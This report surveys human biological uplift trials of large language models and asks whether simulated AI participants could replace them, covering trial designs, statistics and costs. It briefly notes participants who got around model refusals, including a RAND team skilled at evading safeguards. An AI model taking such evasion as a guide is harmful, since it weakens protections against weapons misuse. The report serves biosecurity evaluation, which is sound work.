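# Replacing human novices with simulated AI participants in biological uplift trials

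## What an uplift trial measures and why a substitute is wanted

A biological uplift trial measures how much access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, improves people's performance on biology tasks relevant to weapons risk. Researchers recruit participants, most often novices with little or no training in the biology involved, and assign some to work with the model and others without it. Developers and governments want the results because few people have so far had the expertise to make a biological weapon. A model that brought untrained people up to an expert's level would increase the number of people able to do serious harm.

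These trials take months, and new models appear faster than anyone can test them this way. One idea is to simulate the participants by having a second AI model play the novice, question the model under test and attempt the task with its answers. Judging this idea requires knowing what the human trial measures and why quicker tests do not already measure it.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

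The usual test of a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that the model answers without a user. Models' scores on these tests, called standalone scores, are high in biology. In 2025, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, even within the experts' own specialties.

A benchmark score describes the model, but a person who wants to benefit from the model must think of the right question, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that benchmarks leave out hands-on skill and don't show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model, which researchers call elicitation. Benchmarks can therefore overstate how much a model helps novices.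 They can also understate it, because most ask each question once, while a person can return to the model for hours, compare it with other models and revise.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured the gap between how LLMs perform alone and how novices perform with them. They gave biology novices computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks, with either several LLMs or only the internet, and ran LLMs on the same benchmarks without a user. On a molecular biology test, the best standalone model scored 0.492 and the novices with LLM access scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical research questions, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422, so the novices left much of the LLMs' capability unused.

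The loss varies between tests, so an evaluator cannot simply discount the benchmark score by a fixed amount. On a test about human pathogens, the assisted novices matched the average standalone model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, they beat the best standalone model, 0.278 to 0.211, though this result deserves some caution because a few participants found questions from the exam posted online. Even without that result, the novices reached about half of the best model's score on one test and 70% on another, and an evaluator could not have predicted which to expect from the standalone scores.

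Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. A model that fails an easy test of biological knowledge is probably not dangerous, but passing one is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the public benchmarks developers most often report saturate rapidly, with uncertain implications for the actual risk.

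### The quantity an uplift trial estimates

An uplift trial measures what people can do with a model that they could not do without it, rather than testing the model's knowledge alone. One group, the AI arm, has access to the model. The comparison group, the internet-only arm, can use search engines, videos and published papers, because a would-be attacker already has those. In 2024 OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* described a trial with 100 participants that used existing internet resources as the baseline. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in talent and background, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the model.

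Write p_AI for the share of the AI arm that completes the task and p_net for the share of the internet-only arm that does. Uplift can then take either of two forms:

- as a difference, p_AI − p_net, in percentage points;
- as a risk ratio, p_AI ÷ p_net, where 1 means no effect.

The ratio of two success rates and the difference between them can give quite different impressions. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 is a fivefold uplift but a difference of 0.4 percentage points, while a rise from 40% to 60% is a 1.5-fold uplift and a difference of 20 points. Someone estimating how many additional attempts would succeed needs the difference, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes.

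Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups. Their adjusted accuracies were about 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them, a ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. When there is any effect, an odds ratio is further from 1 than the ratio of accuracies, so a simulation built to reproduce 4.16 as the ratio of accuracies would overstate the uplift.

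The ratio also requires dividing by zero when nobody in the internet-only arm succeeds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the ratio and treats an infinite value as a sign that the model has enabled something people could not do at all. That reading is sound if the true success rate without the model is zero, but a small trial may well record no successes when the true rate is higher. If 5% of novices can do a task unaided, a group of ten will contain no successes about 60% of the time.

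Neither form means anything until the trial's designers state the population, the task and the time limit. Hong and colleagues state all three for their trial, run by the research organisation Active Site: 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, five laboratory tasks with success criteria fixed in advance, and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They found no significant difference in completing the core tasks, and that result is specific to those people, those tasks and the models of mid-2025. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the general case for reading single studies this way. It also documents how loosely the field uses the word "uplift". The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI safety institute reserves it for harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used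 it for improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

### What a human trial costs

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, wrote in an account published by the AI evaluation organisation METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and needed a dedicated team of four for over a year. The team designed and piloted the tasks, obtained ethics approval, recruited participants and supervised eight weeks of sessions. Four new frontier models launched while the trial was running. Companies typically plan to release a model days or a few weeks after they finish training it, so a trial of this kind cannot inform the release of the model it tests.

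Righetti considers money a lesser obstacle than the shortage of staff who can organise such a study and run it well. He puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, so the trial's cost is within the range of leading benchmarks. Benchmarks have the advantage that anyone can rerun them on the next model, but he notes that models now beat most of them within months. Most of a trial's costs are also fixed, and adding another model for the same participants to use is straightforward.

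A simulation would mainly save calendar time. The same few people would still have to design the tasks, define success and read long transcripts to find where a model gave wrong advice.

Righetti does not propose simulated participants. His remedy is a separate series of human trials, perhaps two a year at first, whose results would validate the benchmarks that companies run on every model in between. He attaches a condition: the release has to be reversible, so that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial turns out badly. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters anyone needs to run it, has no such option. Vaccaro and colleagues propose something similar in statistical form, a regression that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

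U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from earlier human trials. They would run new human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a set threshold. But very few trials exist to fit the weights to. A simulated trial could replace the benchmark in either scheme as the quick test that human results periodically correct. It would at least include something that behaves like a user.

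When a release is near, the current alternative is a very small human trial. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-release comparison in which ten novices used the new model and ten used Kimi K3, an existing one, to write a plan for a weapons-relevant task. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and the report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. No group worked without a model, so the trial has no p_net and cannot yield an uplift figure as defined above. The low scores support the report's conclusion because the difference p_AI − p_net can never exceed p_AI, but ten people per group is a small sample for showing that p_AI is low.

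Righetti expects expert teams to be harder to recruit than novices, and success in novel research to be harder to define than success at an established procedure. Demand for a substitute is therefore likely to be greatest for trials with experts, where there are the fewest human results to check it against.

He also does not treat the human trial's result as the truth. Participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well (40% never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them troubleshoot), and a determined attacker with more time might do better. A simulation that reproduced the trial perfectly would also reproduce the participants' inexperience with AI.

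### Three substitutes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a trial uses a harmless task, such as writing a workable plan for growing a common laboratory cell line. The task can be run without a human participant in three ways, and each measures something different.

The model under test can work alone. It receives the assignment, perhaps with search and other software tools, and produces a plan. The result is a standalone score, even if the model has tools and is called an agent. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including this condition in every uplift study, alongside people alone and people with AI, because it shows whether the assisted participants merely passed on the model's own answer. It cannot replace either of the other conditions.

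A separate AI model, the simulator, can play a novice who consults the model under test. It receives the assignment and an instruction to behave like an untrained person, then decides what to ask, interprets the replies and writes the plan that graders score. To measure uplift, the designer must also run the same simulated novice with only the internet. If the simulator draws on biology that a real novice would lack, a fault known as competence leakage, the internet-only success rate rises and the measured uplift can shrink. This error is dangerous in a safety test because it can make the model under test look safer than it is.

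An AI agent can also play an expert who consults the model being tested. The difficulty is nearly the opposite of playing a novice, because the agent needs the expertise and judgement to catch the tested model's mistakes. When the tested model is the most capable one available, there may be no better-informed model to play the expert, and the exercise comes close to a model consulting itself.

### What has been tried in biology

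By late 2026, no published biological uplift trial appears to have used simulated participants as novices or experts, though two pieces of work come close.

The closer of the two is a prototype from a three-day hackathon in April 2026. In *Biorisk-gym*, Dalal, Kasarla and Laino (2026) object that human uplift studies take far longer than the time between a model's completion and its release. In their system, one AI model adopts a persona, such as a graduate student in molecular biology, and holds a six-turn conversation with the model under test. Another model rates each reply for engagement, specificity and accuracy. The researchers ran twelve scenarios on each of three models, and in 39% of the runs the highest-rated reply came after the first turn. They take this as evidence that single-question tests underestimate risk. However, some of this result would be expected by chance, because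 the highest of six noisy ratings will often come after the first.

The prototype's "uplift score" rates the model's replies. The persona never attempts a task itself, and no second persona works without the model, so the system measures neither p_AI nor p_net. Because the formula multiplies by engagement, a model that declines to help scores low regardless of its knowledge. The paper also shows signs of haste, naming one model as persona and judge in one sentence and a different one a few lines later. Dalal and colleagues make modest claims for the prototype. They had $15 of computing credit and made no comparison with human participants. They say the biggest limitation is that the model playing the user has to understand the subject well enough to ask about what matters.

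RAND researchers Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) used a simpler way to simulate an expert. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, they tested whether AI agents could operate specialised biological software, and wrote the instructions at several levels of detail "designed to simulate increasing actor knowledge". More biological detail did not reliably help, and on one task many models appeared to do worse with it, probably because the added information did not address the agents' errors. A real expert might have seen those errors and responded to them, which a fixed prompt cannot do, so these results are weak evidence of how a simulated expert who takes part in the conversation would perform.

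Most of the evidence on simulated users therefore has to come from other fields, and applies to biology only by analogy. Companies that build customer-service and other business agents already test them on simulated users, for much the same reasons. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes human role-play as slow, inconsistent and expensive, and advises validating the simulated user before relying on its conversations. Two other papers give this advice some support. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found only limited and inconsistent agreement between AI stand-ins and the human participants of twelve earlier studies. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing the model that played a retail customer moved the tested agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points.

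## Human trials on written tasks: the results a simulation would have to match

Simulated participants have their best chance of replacing people on written tasks, because an AI agent can submit an answer, a design or a plan just as a person can. Human trials of this kind began in 2023, and their results differ widely. The first two found no statistically significant benefit from a model. Zhang and colleagues later found novices more than three times as accurate with LLMs as without. But a 2026 trial with 139 participants in biology found no material gain, so better models can explain only part of the variation. The trials also differed in who took part, how often the model refused to answer and how experts scored the work. A simulation has to copy those conditions for its result to be comparable with the human one.

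### The first trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise, in which people play the attacker, that RAND ran with the models of summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers each wrote a plan for a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two LLMs, called A and B in the paper. RAND aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with LLM experience, so the participants were not novices in the sense used so far.

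Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored alone first, heard the reasons behind the highest and lowest scores, and then gave final scores. The main measure was a plan's viability:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in either operations or biology but weak in the other. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

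The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with an LLM averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), but a comparison of four teams with eight can detect only a very large effect. Mouton and colleagues' test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A simulated gain of half a point would not contradict this trial. Walsh (2024) added in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND may have overstated the result when it concluded that LLMs do not increase the risk of an attack, because the exercise tested only the writing of plans.

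Scores differed far more between teams than between the two conditions. Among the twelve teams, viability ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. RAND also formed three extra teams for one of the scenarios, all with access to an LLM, and left them out of the significance test. Two of these had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was made up of people skilled at getting past a model's safeguards, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen. Judging by the chat logs, this team owed its biology score to careful reading of published research rather than to the model. Its score also wasn't subject to the experts' discussion, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The same reduction would have put it behind the best of the twelve.

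The teams' accounts help explain why the models made so little difference. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. LLM B answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers. One team said it had obtained the information it needed from LLM B, but its plan received the lowest score of the twelve. Designers therefore can't judge the quality of a simulated participant's work by its reported satisfaction with the answers. A simulation that ran LLM A without its safeguards would also test something different from the human trial.

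OpenAI published its trial in the same month, January 2024, and tested individuals instead of teams. Fifty participants were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each participant completed five written tasks, covering successive stages in creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it contained the key steps) and for completeness (whether it contained the details needed to carry out those steps), without knowing which arm it came from. An answer that missed an early step received no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task. Under this rule, a simulated novice that never makes elementary mistakes will score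 much higher than a real novice, even if it has little more knowledge.

With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points and their completeness by 0.82, while the students' accuracy rose by 0.25 and their completeness by 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though according to a footnote, total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. The correction guards against false alarms, but in a safety test a missed danger can do more harm than a false alarm, and OpenAI raises this objection to relying on significance.

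The experts and students in the trial used different models, so it does not show that experts benefit more from a model than students do, and a simulation should not be required to reproduce that difference. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent time trying to get around its refusals. By OpenAI's count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, against about 1% of the experts'. The groups also differed in experience with AI, as around half the students but very few of the experts used LLMs every day. A simulation could easily separate the effect of the model version from differences between the groups by giving both versions to both kinds of simulated participant, but there are no human results to check two of the four combinations against.

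Some participants with access to GPT-4 never used it, and others used nothing else. OpenAI let them choose because real users also choose. Simulated participants instructed to consult the model would not reproduce the first group. The gain in completeness may partly reflect how much each arm wrote down, because LLMs write long answers while people often leave out details they have found. A simulated participant in the internet-only arm is itself an LLM and will probably write at length, which could remove this part of the gain.

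OpenAI also recorded participants' searches and messages. Such records could show whether a simulated user adapts its questions and corrects the model's mistakes about as well as a person does.

### Questions with known answers

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, replaced open-ended plans with benchmark questions and coding tasks that a grader can mark right or wrong. One cohort of ten people with mostly non-scientific backgrounds, including graduates in English, film and sociology, answered multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without LLMs. A separate cohort had 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience, most of whom did a single long task, either with LLMs or without. The time limit was an hour and a half for most written questions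 and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

The odds ratio of 4.16 has a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy in the internet-only condition was about 5%, so that interval corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 12% to 27% with LLMs. A simulation result anywhere in this range would be consistent with the size of the effect in the human trial.

The average conceals large differences between tasks:

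- On the Virology Capabilities Test, the mean score was 0.051 without LLMs and 0.277 with them.
- On a test about human pathogens, it was 0.104 without and 0.413 with.
- On one coding task it was 0.167 without and 0.778 with, while on another nobody in either condition scored at all.
- On a long virology design task, the novices without LLMs did slightly better, 0.582 to 0.534, a difference that was not significant.

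Zhang and colleagues gave everyone doing the virology design task the published paper on which it was based. They suspect that participants therefore had to read information rather than search for it. Because the novices already had the key source, they had less need of a model. Competence leakage could have the same effect in a simulation if the simulator model learned the contents of such a paper in training.

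The small cohorts limit what a simulation can be checked against. The study's allocation of questions implies about 390 answers to the written questions from ten people, or nearly 40 each. That is a reasonable basis for estimating their average performance but a poor one for estimating how much novices differ from one another, and more answers from the same ten would hardly improve the second estimate. The long tasks had about 15 participants each, which leaves seven or eight per condition.

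Alternating between conditions can also make the measured effect too small, because what a participant learned from a model on Monday could help with an internet-only question on Tuesday and raise the internet-only score. Simulated participants can start each question with no memory of the last one. This prevents the carryover, but it also makes the experiment different from the one the ten people took part in.

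Some of the novices had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, and one person in the internet-only condition mentioned past laboratory work. To reproduce these results, a designer has to simulate people who know little biology but may be better than average at using AI.

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with LLMs outscored experts without them on three of the four tests for which they had expert scores. The novices scored higher on the virology test, 0.277 to 0.222, and on the pathogen test, 0.413 to 0.310. The experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, 0.325 to 0.253. The comparison favors the novices, though, because they had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions and the experts had 15 to 30. A simulation meant to reproduce the expert scores has to impose the same short limit, and it is not obvious what limit would be equivalent to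 an expert's half hour for an agent that reads a paper in seconds.

### Why models alone outscored the people using them

Novices with LLMs usually scored below the best standalone model, though they could have come closer by pasting in each question and submitting the reply. Zhang and colleagues found direct requests for the answer in 80.5% of the cases they examined, but they also found attempts to check the model's output in 83.1% and doubts about which of several models to believe in about half. One participant on the virology test noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other and then searched the literature.

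Checking a model's answer is sensible when the checker can recognise a right one, but novices often can't, and may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues observed that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which fits this explanation, though they did not assign anyone to defer. Part of the gap also comes from hindsight, because the researchers could pick the best standalone model for each test after seeing the scores, while participants had to choose among several without knowing which was best. Participants sent about a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

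The percentages describing participants' behaviour are an imperfect basis for tuning a simulation, because an LLM assigned the labels from participants' written notes and any habit that nobody wrote down is missing. The percentages also correspond to counts out of 77, although the study had 57 participants, which suggests that the unit is one person's work on one benchmark and that some people count several times. The much-quoted finding that 89.6% of participants had little trouble with the models' safeguards comes from the same labels, and means that the notes mentioned no trouble in 69 of 77 cases.

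Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. When they said they were 100% confident, those with LLMs scored about 0.45 on average and those without about 0.35. Scores with LLMs rose over the course of most tasks, while scores without them hardly moved. These patterns are useful checks because a simulated novice could match the human final score without working as the humans did, for instance by getting everything right in the first five minutes and then losing points at random.

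A simulation can easily miss the human result in two ways. If the simulated novice copies every reply, it will score about as well as the standalone model, and the gap between the human and model scores will disappear. If it checks replies using knowledge a novice lacks, it will correct the model's mistakes and may outscore the model. To reproduce the human score, the simulated novice has to reject some good advice and accept some bad advice, in roughly the proportions that people do.

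### Attack plans written with newer models

Since 2025, developers have again tested participants on writing open-ended plans, now with more capable models. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes a trial in which participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored on average 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and those with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. These are ratios of average scores, not risk ratios, so they do not show whether more people produced a workable plan. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as one factor in Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for samples as small as 8 to 10 people.

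Anthropic later tested experts. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhD-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task with the model as with the internet alone. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports average scores of 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without, a statistically significant gain. But the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

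The Mythos figures give a ratio of about 1.7, the same as for Sonnet 4 a year earlier, but the two models may not have been equally helpful because the participants and tasks were different. A strong comparison group also limits the ratio. When experts score 0.37 without help, the ratio cannot exceed 2.7, even if everyone in the AI arm writes a perfect plan. A simulated trial with experts should therefore aim to match the two scores separately. If the simulator had too much knowledge and scored 0.55 without the model under test, the ratio could not exceed 1.8, however much that model helped.

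Amazon's results point the other way. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an unreleased model with 527 participants, spread across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Biology participants needed at least one completed college course in a relevant life science but no degree in one. The researchers invited over 7,000 people and vetted more than 2,000 who registered. Each participant received a fictional target, a small budget and a page on the attacker's life and motives.

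The human participants were therefore also playing a role, and a simulated participant could be given the same page word for word. The entry rules are much harder to transfer, because a recruiter can turn away a person who knows too much biology, while a simulator model has to respond as if it lacked that knowledge.

The biology participants fell into three groups. Forty-five wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day, 45 wrote a plan without the model and did not revise it, and 49 had the model from the start. Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure uplift in two ways, by comparing plans written from scratch with and without the model, and by comparing each revised plan with its first draft. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used a model.

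The researchers set a demanding standard for material uplift. On at least one measure of plan quality, the improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The biology results did not meet this standard. By the same rule, the 0.88-point gain that OpenAI found among experts would have fallen just short, because 10% of the 9-point range on a scale from 1 to 10 is 0.9. Amazon's result of "no material uplift" and Anthropic's ratio of 1.7 may therefore disagree less than they appear to.

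Still, two features of the trial make its biology result more informative than the early null results. The same design detected material uplift in the radiological scenario, so it could find an effect. The second-day comparison was also biased towards finding uplift, because nobody revised a plan without the model. Any improvement from a second attempt alone would have counted as uplift, yet the biology result still did not reach material uplift.

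Gupta and colleagues also asked the experts to rate the model's instruction. In biology, the experts judged it at least as good as teaching by someone with a PhD in 19% of cases, above the researchers' warning level of 10%. Participants therefore sometimes received expert-level instruction, yet their plans did not improve materially. As with the benchmark questions, much of what the model could offer did not reach the work people handed in. An evaluator who graded only the model's replies in a simulated conversation would have recorded a warning and missed the null result.

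### What a simulation has to reproduce

A simulation can match the average effect of a model and still be wrong about risk, because risk depends heavily on the few people who do best. OpenAI therefore also counted the answers that scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level it treated as concerning. Suppose a model raises the average score in a trial from 4 to 5. Nobody comes near 8 if all scores fall within a point of the average, but a few people may reach it if scores vary widely. Running one simulator model a hundred times with the same instructions does not reproduce this variation, because the runs differ only by chance, while people differ in education, persistence and willingness to go along with the task. In the RAND exercise, for example, one internet-only team used the first page of its attack plan to dispute the scenario it had been given.

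The human evidence is weakest on this point. Mouton and colleagues published a score for every team, but there were only fifteen teams. In the pre-release trial of Beam, nine of ten users scored zero, so the task was too hard to distinguish one novice from another. There is more evidence on the averages and on the gap below the standalone score, as the following table shows.

| Pattern | Human results to match | How a simulation can miss it |
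|---|---|---|
| Level in each arm | Zhang and colleagues: 0.051 with the internet and 0.277 with LLMs on the virology test; 0.104 and 0.413 on the pathogen test. Mouton and colleagues: 3.52 and 3.30 out of 9 for attack plans. | The simulated novice knows too much biology, so the internet-only score is too high. |
| Difference between arms | OpenAI: 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, with different versions of GPT-4. Gupta and colleagues: no material uplift in biology. | The model refuses more or less often than it did in the human trial, or graders reward longer answers. |
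| Spread between people | Mouton and colleagues: from 1.98 to 5.11 among the twelve main teams, and from 1.25 to 5.24 among all fifteen. | Every simulated participant is a copy of the same one, so too few do very badly or very well. |
| Gap below the standalone score | Zhang and colleagues: 0.253 against 0.492 for the best model alone on the molecular biology test, and 0.422 against 0.605 on LAB-Bench, but no gap below the average model on the pathogen test. | The simulated novice copies every reply, or corrects the model's mistakes with knowledge a novice would not have. |

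## Human trials at the laboratory bench, and what a text-only participant cannot reproduce

In every trial described so far, graders marked participants' written work. Two groups of researchers have instead had novices work with physical materials in a wet lab and judged what they made. In the larger trial, run by Active Site, access to AI did not significantly improve completion of the core tasks, although Zhang and colleagues found that models released at about the same time greatly improved novices' answers to written questions.

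A simulated participant produces only text. It can write "I transfer the sample", but that sentence doesn't show whether a novice would have done so without spilling or contaminating the sample.

### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 participants in the Boston area and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques involved. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so these novices were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the internet-only arm. The 39 sessions ran from late June to late August 2025.

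Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Firewalls blocked the internet-only arm from using LLMs, and nobody in either arm could email or message an outsider. The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial and that arm got access to both, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models.

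The scoring was blind. Participants handed in samples under secret codes, and two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected them. Staff grouped samples from both arms together before testing them, mostly with instruments that counted cells or read DNA.

Together, the five tasks use low-risk materials to model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The table shows the share of participants in each arm who succeeded.

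| Task | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (measuring small volumes of liquid accurately) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (keeping human cells growing over several generations) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Virus production (making a virus that cannot replicate by itself) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification (measuring the amount of a genetic molecule) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
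| Core sequence (cell culture, cloning and virus production) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059).

The main outcome was completion of the core sequence, which meant passing three separate exercises. Participants did not use the DNA they had assembled to make the virus, and they did not have to buy materials or equip a laboratory. Even the few who completed the sequence therefore did not show that they could make a virus on their own.

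### Why so few completions settle so little

In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, four people in the AI arm completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet-only arm. Two more successes in the AI arm would have turned the apparent loss into an apparent gain. The paper warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

The researchers had planned for many more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the sequence, a difference they would have a 90% chance of detecting with about 75 people per arm. For the internet-only arm, they assumed a 53% success rate in cell culture, which was close to the actual rate. But they also assumed 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production, and the actual rates were 18% and 12%.

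A model that doubled the odds of success would raise the completion rate from the observed 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial the size of theirs would detect such an effect only about 36% of the time. The formula behind their original plan implies that detecting it reliably would take more than 400 people per arm.

How much the trial rules out depends on whether uplift is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, which excludes the 21.6-point gain the researchers planned for. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a halving and a doubling. A risk ratio of 2 in a simulated trial would therefore be consistent with the human result, but a gain of 15 percentage points would not.

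Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate a 1.42-fold gain, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they had not planned the analysis in advance, but it draws on far more successes. A modest benefit seems more likely than none.

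Multiplying the success rates for the individual tasks doesn't give the completion rate for the whole sequence. In the internet-only arm, the three rates multiply to 1.2%, but 6.6% of participants completed all three tasks. This is partly because only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. The same people also tended to succeed repeatedly. Five of the nine who produced virus also succeeded at cloning, compared with 18% of the whole arm. If simulated participants are all copies of one another, the simulation will miss this pattern and make completion look much rarer than it is, even if it matches the success rate for each task.

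The AI arm did get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through the whole task. In a model that accounts for this, the probability that AI helped people progress is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. But on one measure fixed before the trial, the milestone for partial success at virus production, the two arms were level at 13%.

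AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. That difference might matter to someone with a deadline, but a simulation that recorded only final success would not show it.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

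On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI finished, as did one of the five without it. After a second attempt for those who had failed, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. The final gap is one person, and experts had helped participants in either group who got stuck, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the size of the uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues present it as a test of whether such a study is feasible.

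One person in each group completed every stage, but the test found no protein in either sample. The bacteria had grown overnight as expected, so both people had good reason to think they had succeeded. An agent describing the same work in text would have reported success too, and without a physical sample to test, nobody could have corrected it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, because most people managed it without AI. They recommend tasks that very few people could complete unaided. But if hardly anyone succeeds with AI either, as in the Active Site trial, the comparison again reveals little. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing a procedure into segments and letting each participant attempt every segment, even after failing the one before, as Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend.

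### What is known about 2026 models

By late 2026, nobody appears to have published a bench trial using that year's models. The closest substitute is a SecureBio and RAND analysis of old transcripts, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It reports that the models in the Active Site trial frequently gave wrong advice and that newer models advise more accurately. In its example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

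Active Site's records fit this account. In the cloning task, the AI arm submitted its first request for materials sooner than the internet-only arm but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. If newer models choose the correct materials, a new trial would be more likely to find a larger effect in cloning than in any other task.

Better advice need not mean more uplift, because novices can still ignore it or carry it out badly. They might also ask a 2026 model different questions. Righetti adds, in an account published by METR (2026), that other developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so a trial may understate what the same model will later help people do. He considers it unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

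### What the participants' logs would require of a simulation

Active Site kept chat transcripts, search histories and screen-time records, and surveyed participants during the trial. A designer could use this data to check whether simulated participants behave like people who have to do the lab work rather than just describe it.

People in the AI arm averaged 23 prompts a day, but individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Hong and colleagues found that 40% never uploaded an image, but the true share was probably somewhat lower. They could count uploads only for OpenAI's and Google's models because their Claude records did not include files. Claude accounted for about a quarter of all use, and anyone who sent images only to Claude would be counted as never having sent one.

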